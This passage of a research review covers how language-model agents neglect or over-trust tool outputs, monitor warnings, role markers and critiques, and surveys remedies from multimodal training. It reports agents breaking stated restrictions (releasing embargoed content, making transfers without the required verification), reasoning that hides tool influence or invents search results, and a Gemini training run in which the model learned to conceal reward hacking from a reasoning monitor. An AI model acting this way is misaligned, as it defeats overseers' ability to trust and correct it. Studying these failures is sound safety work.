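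Search-R1 searched more often after the message reporting a failure, but in 72% of the wrong answers that followed, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a model learned in training to ignore such messages, since Search-R1's reward never gave credit for answering "unknown". But Chandradevan and colleagues did not test the Qwen2.5 model that Search-R1 was trained from, and that model might have ignored the message too.

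Wording also affected the result. For Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised average abstention from 75.6% to 88.7%. When the tool instead returned its usual passages with a low-confidence warning, the two models abstained on only 23.9% of questions, about 3 points more than with no warning. A warning alongside plausible text may have little effect, even on models that usually abstain when the tool returns a clear refusal.

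### Wrong results that models accepted

In that study, 65% of the wrong answers given with the ordinary tool copied words from an irrelevant passage, so the same agents can also trust their tools too much. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this by altering what tools returned to 14 models. In the search test, they rewrote the results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. In the summarising test, a second language model supplied document summaries that each contained one false claim. In the arithmetic test, they multiplied or divided a code interpreter's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half of the cases.

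| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Wrong result adopted, all questions | Wrong result adopted, questions the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code interpreter | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column shows how often models trusted a tool output that was false. Four models of the GPT family solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but adopted the false output on about half or more of the problems they could solve. In a smaller test, the newer models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the false search results, and 33% to 40% of those on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

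Some of this trust is reasonable. A model's training data can't show whether a country has changed its leader since training ended, and in this test all the search results gave the same false answer. A working interpreter also makes far fewer arithmetic mistakes than a language model. Trust is more clearly an error when the answer is implausible, such as when search results named "11" as Germany's chancellor. Models adopted unrelated answers like this in 12.6% of cases.

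Six models adopted 40.2% of false code-execution outputs when the interpreter returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs and 3.8% when they appeared under a heading for background information. For search results, the source made little difference. Yang and colleagues note that the conditions also differed in whether the model could call the tool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label on the text. The results still show that a test with text pasted into a prompt can badly underestimate how far an agent will trust a tool.

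This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues' finding that models override correct results from the same kind of tool. One possible explanation is that their models had often written out a long solution before receiving the output, and so already had an answer of their own. In the arithmetic test, a model could call the interpreter before working anything out. This would fit Osaka and colleagues' finding that a model relies less on an image once it has written down the relevant facts. But the two tool studies also used different models, and one used much harder problems, so they can't confirm the explanation.

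Tools that interpret images can override a model's own reading of an image. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song et al., 2026) analysed 15,782 calls by an agent that could use tools to read text in a picture, detect objects and so on. The researchers had the model commit to an answer just before and just after each call. The answer changed from wrong to right in 11.8% of calls and from right to wrong in 9.9%. The rest changed nothing in the short term.

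One sample contained 309 cases where the tool was wrong and the model had been right. The model kept its correct answer in most of these cases but switched to a wrong one in 43 (13.9%). This figure is rough because a vision-language model decided which tool outputs were wrong, and two runs of this labelling disagreed on 35% of the sample. Some answers might also have changed without the false output.

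A direct contradiction had a much stronger effect. Liu, Song and colleagues showed the model photographs of clearly visible objects and added a false report that a detector had found no such object. The model's average probability that the object was visible fell to 0.142, compared with 0.993 when the report was true. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradict the picture raised the average only to 0.461. The model treated the detector's report almost as proof, although it could have checked the report against the photograph.

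Liu, Song and colleagues built a small classifier that reads an agent's transcript and blocks tool calls that seem unlikely to help. It cut the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02 with little change in accuracy. Most of the calls it removed would not have changed the answer, so the classifier saves money more than it protects against false results.

When two tools disagree, an agent has to decide whether to trust either. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other differed in a single detail that should have made the agent refuse or ask a question. In one case, a file's own data gave its version as 2024 but an official register listed 2025, and the agent was supposed to confirm the version before writing a briefing.

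The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, with an average of 28%. Models usually completed the sound task, but proceeded the same way when the records disagreed. When the problem became apparent only during the work, the agent had already seen it in a tool's result in 74% of the failures. An agent that proceeds despite conflicting records has trusted one and neglected the other, so the failure can count as both over-trust and under-use.

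Some agents also mentioned a restriction and then broke it. GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 stated that a required verification tool was missing and made $500 transfers anyway. These agents had clearly processed the information, so making it more visible would probably not have been enough to stop them.

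Tools can lower a model's accuracy even when nobody tampers with them. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that tools raised Qwen3-8B's score on GAIA, a test of practical research tasks, from 4.8% to 15.2%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, tools lowered its score from 44.9% to 39.9%. Żywot and colleagues attribute the drop to search results that displaced the model's correct knowledge, but they did not test this against other explanations, such as the extra steps distracting the model.

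### Influence that models do not disclose

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and supervisors would like to use it to learn which information affected the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works as well for tool outputs as for users' messages. Its evaluation, FACE-Eval, has models give an opinion or explanation, for example about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. It also reveals one of the user's preferences, such as that they are conservative, by placing the same text in either the user's message or a tool's result.

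Gema and colleagues counted how often an answer followed the preference and, among those answers, how often the reasoning stated a decision to do so. If F is the first rate and D the second, the share of all answers that followed the preference without disclosing it is

undisclosed influence = F × (1 − D)

Suppose half of all answers follow the preference. If this is disclosed in the reasoning for 80% of those answers, 10% of all answers follow the preference without disclosure. If the disclosure rate is only 50%, that share is 25%.

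All 15 open-weight models disclosed the influence less often when the preference came from a tool. The increase in the undisclosed share ranged from 3 percentage points for Gemma 4 E4B to 21 for Qwen3.5-27B. Models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it. A language model made all of these judgements. A second one reproduced the main pattern, but the two often differed on the exact rates.

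Asking for disclosure did not reliably solve the problem. Instructing models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became worse at disclosing what they had taken from the user. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning had small and inconsistent effects.

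Gema and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Luna as a monitor to rate how far each answer had been tailored to the user. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, the monitor would rate the tailored one higher about 71% to 73% of the time. Seeing the model's reasoning helped the monitor slightly when the preference came from the user, but made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, benefited from the reasoning in both cases.

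A model may therefore have used a tool's output even if its reasoning doesn't mention it. It may also accept a false output after noticing a problem with it. When two of the Qwen3 models tested by Yang and colleagues adopted a false result from the interpreter, their reasoning noted a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false search or code results warned the user. A conflict test is a more dependable way to find out whether a model relies on a tool's output than the model's own account.

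FACE-Eval does not show that models conceal anything deliberately, or that training caused them to leave out tools when they name their sources. Gema and colleagues wrote the tool call into the transcript, and each model only continued from there. Models' reasoning might reveal more in tasks they cannot complete without writing out the steps.

### How further training changed trust in search

Yang and colleagues made one of the few comparisons of models before and after training. They used several methods to train three models on questions with true and false search results. The examples for supervised fine-tuning included successful runs in which the model resisted a false result. Direct preference optimization used pairs of responses to the same false result and trained the model to prefer the one that resisted it. Group relative policy optimization rewarded correct answers whether the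 search results were true or false. The table gives the share of false results that each model adopted.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83.1% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8% | 78.6% | 67.4% | 71.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.2% | 71.6% | 66.1% | 68.1% |

Only preference optimization lowered the rate in all three models, and it did so by less than 5 points. Supervised fine-tuning made two of the models more trusting, even though the training data included examples of resistance. It also lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy when results were true, from 94.5% to 85.6%.

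If the model adopts the false result in every attempt at a question, all the attempts get the same score, and reinforcement learning has no difference to learn from. With adoption rates this high, that may have happened often, though Yang and colleagues don't report how often. Their training runs were also small, so a developer with more data and computing power might get better results.

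## Evidence on monitor warnings, critiques and other oversight signals

Researchers have hardly tested whether training teaches a language model to ignore a monitor's warnings. A proper test would train a model on warnings that are sometimes its only source for a fact it needs. Most of the evidence concerns related signals, such as quality labels in training text, instructions in a privileged role, and critiques of a model's answers. A few recent studies give agents warnings but do not train them on those warnings. In each case it matters whether the signal contained information the model could not get elsewhere, and whether the model used it.

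### Labels in training text

Models learn to use an added label well when it describes the text that follows. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. In one version, a classifier scored every sentence for toxicity (insults, threats and the like), and the researchers put a "good" tag before each acceptable sentence and a "bad" tag before the rest. When prompted with the "good" tag, the trained model wrote text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without tags.

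Both models were trained on the same toxic sentences, so a model that ignored the tags would have scored about the same as the one trained without them. Tags also reduced personal information in generated text and style errors in generated Python code.

The tag is useful because it comes before the sentence, when the model has not yet read it. Since the sentence and the text before it determine the tag, the information the tag adds is simply the model's uncertainty about the tag:

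I(sentence; tag | preceding text) = H(tag | preceding text)

If one sentence in ten is bad and the preceding text gives no hint, a tag that marks the next sentence as good or bad carries an average of 0.47 bits of information. The tag carries much less in the middle of an abusive rant, because the model can guess it from the preceding text. A tag placed after the sentence could not help the model predict that sentence. Korbak and colleagues also found that placing tags before each sentence worked substantially better than tagging each document once.

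Tags introduced late in training worked less well. When Korbak and colleagues added tags only for the last 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens, the model wrote more toxic text than one trained with tags throughout. This resembles adding a channel to a finished model, but the model given tags late also saw fewer tagged sentences, so the comparison can't show whether the timing or the lack of practice made the difference. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to use a tag, as Wang, Bai and colleagues found with the token for relying on the user's text.

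Unlike these tags, a warning usually concerns something the agent has already written or read. Warnings also appear in few training examples, whereas every sentence had a tag.

### Instructions in a privileged role

The *system message* comes from the operator, the company or person who deploys the model. Developers generally intend models to prioritize it over the user's message, and the user's message over a tool's output. Researchers call this ranking the *instruction hierarchy*. A message's role (system, user or tool) is an oversight signal because it indicates which of two conflicting instructions should take priority. The wording alone may not make this clear.

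In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models use an instruction's placement in the system message or the user's message to choose between conflicting instructions. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in plain prose or in the data format JSON. They tested each pair with one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message, and then with both in the user's message. When there was no conflict, the models followed at least 94% of the instructions.

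Moving an instruction into the system message made three of eight models 19 to 45 percentage points more likely to follow it. It made almost no difference to two models and made the other three 15 to 29 points less likely to comply. One of the two unaffected models, Gemma-3-27B, has a chat format with no separate system role, so the software pastes the operator's text into the user's message and the model never receives the signal.

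Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. A probe on its activations predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, against 80% for a classifier based only on which instructions and styles of wording the prompt contained. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe read the activations just before the model began to answer, when it may already have settled on one instruction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the activations. In a test with four of the conflicts, they shifted the activations along an average of four probe directions, which raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%. The model could therefore follow the system message much more often than it did. All of these instructions concerned format, wording or style, so the result may not carry over to safety rules.

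*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) covers more models and separates the effect of a message's role from the effect of its position. The researchers gave 14 open models tasks in which up to five sources gave conflicting instructions. They sent the operator's policy first, either in the system message or as a user message with the same heading. When choosing a tool or a file to write to, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was in the user message, with or without written reasoning. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points.

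Training may still have taught some models to respect a message's role. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. When these models acted, they followed the policy in the developer message in most conflicts. When later messages conflicted with the same policy, the Qwen models usually followed the later messages.

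Written claims of authority can also have too much influence. Laddha and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" supported a wrong answer to a trivia question. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. A warning that merely looks official might therefore have more effect than a real one in the proper role. The models also rarely mentioned it when two instructions conflicted. At most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of the instructions acknowledged the conflict or hedged.

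### How training can make a role redundant

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, show how training meant to teach the instruction hierarchy can make a model less sensitive to roles. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples built for that purpose, then gave it a system message that told it to refuse certain requests and added a sentence that lifted the restriction. The model should stop refusing only if that sentence comes from the operator rather than the user.

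| GPT-3.5 | Refused when the user lifted the restriction | Refused when the operator lifted it |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
| After fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

After fine-tuning, the model treated the two cases almost identically. In this kind of training data, attempts to override the operator appear only in the user's messages, so a model can identify an instruction's source from its wording, which makes the role marker redundant.

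Wang, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples in which the user's text could be read as either data or a request, and the model was always supposed to treat it as data. When they swapped the contents of the system and user roles, the model's answers hardly changed. It had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as grammar checks, whichever role they appeared in.

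They then added examples with the roles swapped, which the model could get right only by distinguishing the system text from the user's. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 96% on one set of difficult test messages and from 33% to 72% on another. The paired photographs of Goyal, Khot and colleagues similarly required a model to use the image to answer correctly.

But the model had found a second shortcut, treating the text nearest the beginning as the operator's instruction. In one test, adding a few harmless sentences before the real instruction cut its accuracy from 100% to below 50%. Training the role markers more intensively made little difference. Increasing the gap between the position numbers assigned to system and user text helped more, although one of Llama's four test scores fell from 90% to 85%. The researchers suspect that models rely on such shortcuts because role markers are rare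 in pretraining text. This is also relevant to the shift of attention that Wang, Bai and colleagues found with user and assistant markers.

The same problem could arise with a monitor. If its messages always appear in the same place and begin the same way, a model could learn to recognise them by those features and never learn what the monitor's role means. It might then overlook a real warning in a new place, or obey a forged one that had the usual features.

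Most of these tests evaluate single replies. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that an earlier benchmark, IHEval, supplied its tool calls and results in advance instead of letting the model run tools in a changing environment.

### Critiques and verdicts

A critique can contain information that the model could not have worked out alone. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models use such information across nine sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge and arithmetic. When a model answered wrongly, a second model, which had the correct answer and for some problems a full solution, explained the mistake. Software removed the answer from the explanation, and the first model tried again, for up to ten attempts in total.

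Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. For each problem set, the researchers estimated the accuracy of an ideal model that used all the feedback. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below this estimate on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, and 3% to 8% below it on the science questions of GPQA.

The models used some of the information in the critiques. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME when the feedback included explanations, compared with about 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But the models didn't make full use of even that simple verdict. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would get every question right by its fourth attempt. With verdicts alone, Llama 4 Maverick reached about 86% after all its attempts. On other multiple-choice tests, models often kept returning to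 the same one or two wrong options.

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that remained after ten rounds for two versions of Claude 3.7. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the test, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the others to faults in the feedback. The first category includes both models that disregarded a critique and models that understood it but could not carry out the correction. When the task was to multiply ordinary numbers using the rules of base 16, no model scored above 20%, which looks more like inability than ignoring feedback. The 100% figures on AIME 2024 rest on few errors, because the test has only 30 problems.

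It is still unclear why models resist critiques. Neither the model's confidence in its first answer nor its familiarity with the topic explained the resistance, and different models resisted on different questions. Jiang and colleagues also generated 25 answers per attempt and discarded those the model had already tried, which raised accuracy but did not close the gap. One possible factor is that the prompt contained all the model's earlier attempts, so the growing record of wrong answers may have weakened the effect of each new critique. That would fit with models keeping their own conclusion after a tool contradicts it.

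Critiques can also change what an agent does. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) presents TRIAD, in which a second model reviews an agent's plan, tells it to proceed, refuse or revise, and explains why. TRIAD adds the explanation to the agent's input so the agent can drop the harmful part of a task and finish the rest. The average success rate of attacks on the agent fell to 10.42% across two benchmarks. Some of that drop may come from the orders to refuse, so the figure does not show how well the agent used the explanations.

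### Warnings shown to working agents

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on warnings. When an agent proposed an action, a second model could predict its consequences and any rules it would break. In the advisory version, the agent read the prediction and decided whether to change the action. In the blocking version, the software checked each action before it ran and returned those with a bad prediction to the agent for revision. The table gives scores out of 100 for office-style computer tasks.

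| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advisory | Safety, blocking | Completion, no prediction | Completion, advisory | Completion, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

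Advisory predictions made two agents slightly safer and two slightly less safe. Blocking made all four safer on these tasks, but it used about six times as many tokens as working without predictions. In a second benchmark of simulated household tasks, blocking raised Gemini's share of tasks completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33% but lowered it for the other three agents.

The agents often responded to advice even though it had little effect on safety. In the computer tasks, they changed their action in 88% to 95% of the cases Zhao and colleagues counted, but safety improved in only 0% to 20%. The two ranges have different denominators, and values such as 12.5% and 16.67% could come from very few cases. Safety gains could also persist when the researchers corrupted the predictions in five ways. An agent may therefore become more careful because a warning appeared, without using its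 content. An ablation test that only removed the warning would make this look like good use of the channel.

There was also some reason to discount the predictions. Zhao and colleagues found that the predicting models could be fairly accurate overall and still miss many of the risky cases, especially several steps ahead. In the main experiment, the same model served as both agent and predictor, so its warnings may have contained little that the agent could not have worked out without them. But predictions from other models also made Qwen3.5-27B less safe.

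A redundant warning can still help a model that does not do the necessary reasoning unprompted. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) uses a puzzle in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading a record can lock the fact it needs to change. Several models often read such records, although they could have foreseen the problem from the rules. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes in Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Putting the same sentence on every record prevented most of them, and worked as well as notes that named what each record would lock. For these models, getting the reminder at the moment of decision mattered more than how detailed it was. None of these warnings helped GPT-4o-mini.

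*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) similarly reports that general safety warnings in the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour for most of the models and kinds of risk it covers. The Claude models improved little because they rarely behaved unsafely without the warnings.

Models do not report their own misbehaviour reliably enough to make up for what a monitor misses. When models were told to report their misbehaviour through a tool, but were not rewarded for using it, they reported only about 16% of the cases they should have.

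### What rare warnings teach

None of these studies trained agents on warnings, but such training could fail if agents rarely need the warnings. Suppose an agent trains on 10,000 episodes and a warning appears in 200 of them. In 180 of those 200, the agent can detect the problem without the warning. For example, it might be warned that a file is still in use after already receiving an error message about it. An agent that ignores warnings can still handle these 180 episodes, so only the other 20 teach it to read them. Ignoring warnings would therefore make it fail at most 0.2% of all episodes.

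If each training update uses 100 random episodes, about 82% of updates will also contain none of those 20. In reinforcement learning, even an update that includes one of them may not teach the agent to heed the warning. If the agent makes eight attempts at each task and heeds a warning in one attempt out of ten, then in 43% of the tasks no attempt heeds it, so training has no such attempt to reinforce.

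False alarms can instead train the agent to ignore warnings. Suppose that 12 of the 20 warnings are false, and that obeying a false one makes the agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed. Always obeying then saves 8 episodes and spoils 12, so training favours ignoring all warnings unless the agent learns to tell true ones from false ones, which it has little chance of doing with 20 examples.

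But the other 180 episodes are redundant only for an agent that notices the problem by itself. A one-line warning may be much easier to read than an error buried in a long log, and Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that networks tend to rely on whichever input they learn from faster. An agent that often misses the error could therefore learn from all 200 episodes to use the warning. It might then stop checking the log and miss problems that the monitor also misses.

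The experiments with reminders suggest that a language model also understands warnings before this training starts. The 20 episodes have to preserve its habit of acting on warnings, rather than teach it what they mean, while the other 9,980 episodes reward it for doing well without them. Goyal, Baek and colleagues found that a similar habit, reliance on text in the prompt, declined when many training examples did not require it.

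### Advice, or a cue to what is graded

The example above treats a warning only as information about the task, but it can also be information about the reward. If training penalises the agent whenever it continues past a warning, all 200 episodes train it to respond. On this view, neglect is the wrong thing to worry about, because agents quickly learn to use a signal that reliably predicts a penalty.

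This is a good objection, but it leaves open what the agent would learn. Suppose that skipping a safety check earns 0.2 extra reward because the agent finishes sooner. A penalty of 1 follows a skipped check 90% of the time if a warning has appeared, and 5% of the time if it hasn't. The expected reward for skipping is then 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 after a warning and 0.2 − 0.05 = +0.15 without one, so the agent learns to do the check when warned and to skip it otherwise. It would look obedient in a test that adds and removes warnings, but it would also skip the check when the monitor had missed a danger. If it later had reason to think that nobody was grading its work, it might ignore the warnings too.

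The quality tags of Korbak and colleagues are also cues of this kind. Training rewarded the model equally for predicting toxic sentences after a "bad" tag and acceptable ones after a "good" tag. The model learned which kind of text each tag predicts, but the loss did not favor one kind over the other.

Some evidence suggests that current models pay attention to grading. OpenAI has published examples of models reasoning about hidden tests and about whether anyone would notice that they had broken an instruction. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that the evidence so far points to models that mostly seek reward or a grader's approval. Neither source tests how models treat a monitor's messages. The agents that responded to simple reminders had no stated reward for doing so,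 which suggests that models can also treat a warning as advice. But those models had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and may have learned from it to associate warnings with penalties.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report Google published in October, gives an example of a model learning the wrong lesson from oversight, though the oversight was a training signal rather than an input channel. In a small run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning reward through shortcuts the designers did not intend) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2%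 at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The model responded strongly to the penalty, but mainly by changing what it wrote about its shortcuts. A monitor reading its reasoning would have had less evidence for a warning at the end of training than at the start.

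## Trials of remedies, and which carry over to tools, retrieval and oversight

Most remedies for a neglected input come from work on networks with separate branches for pictures and sound. A remedy can carry over to a tool's output or a monitor's warning only if a language model has both the fault the remedy corrects and the parts it acts on.

### Slowing the faster input

One cause of unimodal bias is that a network learns faster from one input than from the other. The balancing algorithm of Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues makes the slower branch learn from its own input for a few steps. In 2022, Peng and colleagues proposed slowing the faster branch instead. Their method, *on-the-fly gradient modulation*, compares the size of the branches' outputs at every training step and shrinks the gradient of the branch with the larger output. The method requires a separate output for each input, and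 a language model has no separate output for a passage or a warning.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*, removed that requirement. They run the network with both inputs, then with each input replaced by zeros, and compute

contribution of A = ½ × (output with both − output with B alone + output with A alone)

B's contribution is the mirror image, and the two add up to the network's actual output. The next step is to measure how well each contribution predicts the right answers, using the average log-probability it gives them. Let r be the exponential of A's average minus B's, and let τ be the same quantity computed from running averages over the training so far. The method multiplies A's part of the gradient by

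κ = exp(−α × (r − τ))

where α sets the strength. (The paper's text defines the average with the opposite sign, but its algorithm uses this one, which matches the stated aim.) Suppose α is 1, A's average is −0.5, B's is −1.5, and A's lead has so far averaged 0.5. Then κ is 0.34 for A and 1.27 for B. If A's lead had been 1.0 all along, κ would be 1 for both. The method therefore holds back an input that is pulling further ahead, but not one with a steady lead.

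| Task | Best single input | Ordinary joint training | Peng and colleagues' method | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in CREMA-D, late fusion | 75.9% | 61.1% | 68.2% | 78.5% |
| Emotions in CREMA-D, early fusion | 75.8% | 61.9% | – | 81.5% |
| Digits from noisy images and speech, late fusion | 65.1% | 69.8% | 71.1% | 72.1% |
| Humour from words, gestures and voice, late fusion | 63.5% | 64.5% | – | 66.0% |
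| Sentiment from text and voice, transformer | 80.9% | 80.9% | – | 81.8% |

The gain is very large on CREMA-D, where ordinary joint training made poor use of the video, and one to three points elsewhere. In the last row, the voice was almost redundant, so no method could have gained much from it.

Engineers could apply the adaptive method to a language model by blanking out a tool's output instead of a picture. But κ only scales the gradient, and multiplying the gradient by 1.27 makes little difference if the model can already answer its training examples from memory. The method also needs the model's prediction from each channel alone. A warning without the task, or a passage without the question, predicts very little, so its measured contribution would be mostly noise.

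### Hiding the stronger input

*Modality dropout* blanks out one of two inputs at random during training, so the network has to answer from the other. When the stronger input is missing, the network makes errors which that input would have prevented, and it can learn from them to use the weaker input.

The linear theory shows how much this can help. In the earlier example where inputs A and B had a correlation of 0.75, the network learned B five times as late as A. Suppose engineers hide A in 10% of the training examples. A's covariance with the target falls from 1.0 to 0.9, and its covariance with B falls from 0.75 to 0.675. The ratio of learning times becomes

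1 + (0.9 − 0.8) / (0.8 − 0.675) = 1.8

The drawback is that dropout leaves the network with a weight of 0.25 on B, although the best weight when both inputs are present is 0.11. Its mean squared error on intact data is then 0.008 above the minimum, which is worse than the 0.006 for a network that ignored B completely. Dropout is therefore worthwhile here only if A will sometimes be missing or wrong after training.

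SiMO fits this picture: random dropping helped its cameras work without LiDAR, but could lower the score when both sensors worked.

Engineers can blank out text that a language model reads, but not what it has stored in its weights. The agent in the previous section saw 200 warnings in 10,000 episodes, and 180 of them reported a problem it could detect by itself. If engineers deleted the evidence of the problem from half of those 180 episodes, the number of episodes in which the agent needs the warning would rise from 20 to 110. This proposal is untested, and the agent might learn to stop checking its logs, so training would also need episodes with an error in the log and no warning.

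### Training the inputs apart

Tang and colleagues varied how long they trained sound and video separately, and found that giving the slower input a head start can also restore the balance. They then automated the schedule with a controller that estimates, every five passes through the data, how much information each input supplies alone and how much appears only when the two are combined. The controller pauses the encoder that is far ahead, and starts joint training once the information that appears only in combination has fallen below a set fraction of its peak.

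| Dataset | Best single input | Ordinary joint training | Scheduled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 56.7% | 59.5% | 83.5% |
| AVE (everyday events on video) | 59.4% | 62.7% | 73.6% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 78.6% | 81.8% | 93.8% |
| Coloured digits | 99.3% | 53.3% | 95.8% |

The single-input scores on CREMA-D are far below those Li, Li and colleagues report, so the two sets of gains are not comparable. On the coloured digits, even a network with scheduled training did not match one given only the grey image.

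The pausing seems to matter less than the separate training. On CREMA-D, a controller that never paused either encoder did as well as the best setting. Some of the gain also comes from the joint stage, which adds a separate loss for each input. On the coloured digits, training with those losses but without the schedule reached 75.7%, and the schedule added about 20 points. A lower learning rate in the second stage also helped. On CREMA-D, accuracy fell to 79.6% when the rate was ten times the best one, perhaps because large updates undid the earlier training.

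This remedy needs an encoder for each input and a task that the model can learn from each input alone. Images and audio added to a language model can meet both conditions. For tools, the closest equivalent is a warm start on worked examples before reinforcement learning. After a warm start, ReTool's model kept using its tool, but Pixel Reasoner's still abandoned its image operations. For warnings, engineers would have to start by training the model on whole episodes in which the warning is the only clue.

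### Distilling into the neglected input

Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, attribute the neglect of an input to neurons that the inputs share. If one neuron carries both a useful feature of input A and noise from input B, the network cannot use the feature without also taking in the noise. B's noise then cancels the benefit of B's own useful features, and the network stops relying on B.

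The remedy is *cross-modal distillation*. The researchers train the neglected input's encoder to produce representations close to those of the surviving input's encoder, then return the retrained encoder to the joint network. According to their theory, this spreads the features over more independent directions, which lets the network filter out the noise. A more direct version adds a small network trained to identify which input a representation came from. The encoders learn to produce representations that are hard for it to classify, while keeping the final prediction accurate.

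They tested both versions on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. For the strongest of three existing models, the score rose from 0.920 to 0.935 with distillation and to 0.938 with the direct version. The other two models improved by 0.005 to 0.027. These gains are consistent but small. The theory also assumes that every feature holds the same amount of unique information about the answer.

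Neurons in language models also carry mixtures of features, so the fault may well exist there. But all text passes through the same layers, so there is no separate encoder to replace. The aim also suits oversight poorly, because a warning is most valuable when it differs from what is already in the agent's transcript, and training the model to represent the two alike could erase that difference.

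### Passages that contradict memory

The remedies above mostly assume that a model neglects an input because it is slow or difficult to learn from. With text in a prompt, the more likely cause is that the model can get the training examples right without using the text. Besides filtering for context-critical examples, researchers can add counterfactual ones, in which the text contradicts what the model remembers.

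*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) automated this for two reading tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The software finds the name that answers the question and replaces it throughout the passage with another name of the same type, drawn from a bank of 76,953. The new name becomes the correct answer. In one passage, for example, the Virgin Mary now appears at Lourdes to someone called Kiyomori. The software produced 99,094 examples from about 175,000 questions, but Ju and colleagues have not yet trained a model on them.

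Some examples are also flawed. One places "Amritsar" in Illinois, and a model could learn to follow passages only when they contain such oddities. In another, from TriviaQA, the new answer is Sri Lanka, but the quoted passage still gives the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives, so the example would train a model to contradict its passage. The researchers checked 200 examples and found no errors, but all 200 came from SQuAD.

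Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, did train models on such data. Their dataset, ConFiQA, has 18,000 questions about well-known people and places, each with a passage that contains at least one false fact. For every question they wrote a faithful answer that follows the passage and a "stubborn" answer that states the truth. They then used direct preference optimization, which lowers

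−log σ(β × (F − S))

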